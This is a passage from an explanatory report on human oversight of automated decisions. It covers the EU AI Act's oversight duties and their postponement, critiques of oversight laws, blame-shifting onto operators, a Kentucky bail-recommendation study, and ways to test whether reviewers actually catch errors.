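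| **Explain the advice** | From information to override | No significant overall effect on acceptance | Takes time to read and can reveal disagreements that are not errors |
| **Execute automatically** | Limits the override itself | Safety benefits in models of aircraft encounters | Faulty commands take effect unless the operator stops them in time |

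## Laws that require human oversight

These remedies are optional for employers, but lawmakers increasingly require a person to oversee important automated decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and 14 emphasise a person's discretion to depart from the machine's advice. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word precisely.

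### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight. They cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal proceedings, and some that are part of regulated products. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on it too much). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary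 competence, training, authority and support.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

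One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards on how companies should comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the postponement only delays the problem.

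The July regulation also weakened a training duty that was already in force. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### What the duties secure and what they assume

The table compares the Act's duties with the four conditions for meaningful participation: information, time, skill and authority.

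| Duty | Condition it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand and monitor the system** | Information | Whether the operator can tell that a particular output is wrong |
| **Stay aware of automation bias** | Skill | Whether awareness changes what the operator does |
| **Interpret the output** | Information and skill | Whether the operator has other evidence to check it against |
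| **Disregard, override or reverse the output** | Authority | Whether the operator feels free to do so |
| **Stop the system safely** | Authority | Whether the operator notices the problem soon enough |
| **Assign competent, trained and supported people** | Skill and authority | How long they have for each decision |

The Act mainly secures operators' authority to override decisions, which they often have already. Neither article mentions the time they need to review each decision. A regulator could treat time as part of the "necessary support", but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If a benefits office gives each reviewer 400 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, they have just over a minute for each. A court might decide that oversight at this pace isn't effective, but the articles don't limit how many decisions a reviewer can be given.

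The duty on automation bias is weak if it only requires a warning, since the review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect some providers to treat a warning as enough. They argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 should require providers to reduce the bias. But providers control only some of its causes, such as screen layout, and deployers control others, such as workload. Article 14 explicitly places the duty on providers, but Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share it.

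The Act mentions automation bias, which leads operators to miss necessary overrides, but not algorithm aversion, which leads them to override correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider could comply by making its system report more uncertainty, which would lead operators to reject too many correct outputs. These errors would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. Lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to letting machines decide, but the Act doesn't give that reason.

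Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each catches 60 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84 per cent. But the second check adds little if both people tend to mistake the same lookalikes for matches. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border control, where a false match could lead to an arrest.

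Under the Act, whether a system counts as high-risk can depend on human review. A provider can conclude that its system is exempt because, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may still rely too much on such a system, and no authority checks the provider's conclusion before the system goes on sale.

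### Data protection, aviation and military AI

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Green objects that an organisation can avoid this restriction by having someone approve each decision without examining it. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It treated a score as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depended decisively on it, even if someone at the lender could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

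Article 14 won't apply directly to aircraft, though the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. International procedures require pilots to follow a TCAS collision advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen lacked such a clear rule. Deciding in advance which instruction takes priority is safer than relying on pilots' judgment when they have so little time and information.

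In military policy, the usual phrase is "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Green notes that it has wide support but no agreed meaning. Statements after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 were just as general. According to China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

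A person can be involved in a decision without having much control over it. An officer who approves targets from a computer's list, one every 20 seconds, may have no time to check them and no information except what the computer supplies. The AI Act at least requires overseers to be trained and to understand the system.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that people mostly can't do what oversight policies expect of them. He cites evidence that they follow bad advice, reject good advice and do no better when they get an explanation. In London, police officers using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were.

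Green therefore thinks that requiring oversight can do harm by making a poor system seem acceptable. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court worried about errors in the scores but relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the worry about errors. He thinks a government that wouldn't trust a system without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

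Green's argument is persuasive when officials already know that a system is poor, but some errors appear only after they adopt it. Call workers at the child-welfare hotline, for example, often went against faulty scores. Green acknowledges this finding but thinks most of the evidence contradicts it. His argument is stronger where the reviewer, unlike those workers, sees only the machine's output.

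Lawmakers could also require evidence that oversight works, as Green recommends. His proposal would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and to get public approval before using it. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight scheme for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Lawmakers could start with the systems that make the most decisions, where a test costs least per decision.

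### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the system and the organisations behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where operators made serious mistakes while their instruments gave misleading information.

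Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigation, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet, according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to introduce the system. The investigators were still at fault if they knew how often it was wrong and arrested someone without better evidence.

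The Tempe crash is harder to judge. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she could have watched the road. But it was Uber that had disabled the car's emergency braking and assigned one person to a job previously done by two. A court can hold an operator responsible for what they controlled without excusing the company for the rest.

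The AI Act could help here because it places duties on providers and deployers as well as requiring an overseer. But a deployer may still have little evidence of oversight beyond the overseer's name. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some teams assume an organisational chart is enough to document human oversight. A chart identifies the person to blame after an accident but doesn't show whether they could have prevented it.

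### Recommendations and the cost of an error

Operators who expect blame may consider it when deciding whether to override. Albright studied this in Kentucky, where pretrial officers telephoned judges soon after an arrest to discuss bail. They could tell the judge whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges not require money bail for people at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the algorithm calculated risk as before.

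Albright compared how decisions changed for the two groups in about 131,000 cases. Judges' decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the high-risk group. Among moderate-risk defendants close to the high-risk threshold, they rose by about 40 per cent. A 40 per cent rise would, for example, take such decisions from 20 in 100 to 28 in 100.

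However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, she attributed an increase of 30 to 40 per cent in these marginal cases to the recommendation itself. As a further check, she looked at obviously low-risk people who faced minor charges and had none of the algorithm's risk factors. Judges became about 15 percentage points more likely to release them without money bail.

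The recommendation told most judges nothing new about the defendant, so Albright suggests that it changed what an error would cost the judge. In a simplified version of her model, a judge requires money bail when

*m* × *M* > *d* × *D*

Here *m* is the chance that the defendant misses court or is rearrested if released without money bail, and *M* is the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. *d* is the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, and *D* is the resulting harm to the judge.

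If *d* is 50 per cent, *D* is 1 and *M* is 5, the judge will require money bail when *m* is above 10 per cent. If following a recommendation halves the blame, *M* falls to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent risk now avoids money bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

Albright's results are good evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that expected blame is the reason. She did not measure how much blame judges expected. They may instead have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or, when busy, found it easier to agree than to give even the brief reason required for rejecting a recommendation.

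### When liability encourages accepting or overriding

Fear of blame encourages operators to accept a recommendation if departing from it would make them look responsible for a bad result. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. She also cites a school therapist who was reluctant to let someone go after an algorithm had labelled them high-risk.

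The same fear of blame can encourage overrides when only one kind of error is visible. Judges, for example, may reject recommendations to release people because they could be blamed for a later crime, while a needless detention would go unnoticed. But this fear doesn't explain all overrides, since the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release.

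A badly designed penalty can make an operator override almost everything. Suppose an output has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and accepting a wrong output does as much harm as rejecting a correct one, so the operator should accept it. If the employer punishes a missed override 30 times as severely as a wrong override, the operator is better off overriding whenever the chance of error is above about 3 per cent, and so will reject this output.

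Counting overrides creates a similar problem. Green cites European and British guidance suggesting that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat its decisions as solely automated. If a system makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers feel they must override 50 to prove their independence, at least 40 of those overrides will be wrong. A low override rate may mean that reviewers aren't paying attention or that the system rarely errs, so regulators need a better measure.

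### Testing whether oversight works

A regulator could ask deployers to add outputs known to be wrong to their operators' ordinary work and measure how many the operators catch. Airports already use a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and records whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could test its reviewers with invented claims, as long as it removed the claims before they affected anyone. Pilots and reactor operators would need to take such tests in a simulator.

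The share of errors that reviewers catch means little without the share of correct decisions they wrongly override, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose an office makes 10,000 automated decisions, 200 of them wrong. Its reviewers catch 120 of the errors but also override 3 per cent of the correct decisions, or 294. The office could truthfully report 120 corrected errors, even though only 29 per cent of the overrides were right. With the reviewers, the office ends up with 374 wrong decisions instead of 200, so it would do better without them if the two kinds of error do equal harm.

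The test also needs enough planted errors to give a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. If they catch 80 of 100, it runs from about 71 to 87 per cent. The office should spread the errors through the shift, since in Anthropic's test people stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Planting many errors could also make reviewers more alert than usual, so the test would overstate their normal detection rate.

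Testing reviewers with planted errors works best when the right answer is clear, as when a score has been calculated from the wrong person's records. It is less useful when experts disagree. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men. This might be unfair under the provider's statistical rule, while the employer might consider the individual choices justified. A regulator would have to decide which standard applies before it could judge the reviewers.

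Regulators also need to know whether real overrides improved the results. The AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short. The child-welfare tool predicts whether a child will have to leave home within two years, so an office that deleted its logs after six months couldn't compare its workers' overrides with what happened later. Offices could also have a second reviewer judge a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's output, to find errors the first reviewer accepted.

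Successful appeals also reveal some missed errors, but a low number of appeals wouldn't prove that the decisions were right because, as Green notes, many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review. Appeals would address a concern raised by Ji (2026), who argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about oversight focus on the operator and neglect whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

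Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single disputed decision can rarely prove automation bias, but that experts could examine the working conditions and the time spent on each case. If a reviewer approved a 30-page file in four seconds, they almost certainly didn't read it. The regulator should then ask how many files the deployer expected that reviewer to approve in a day.
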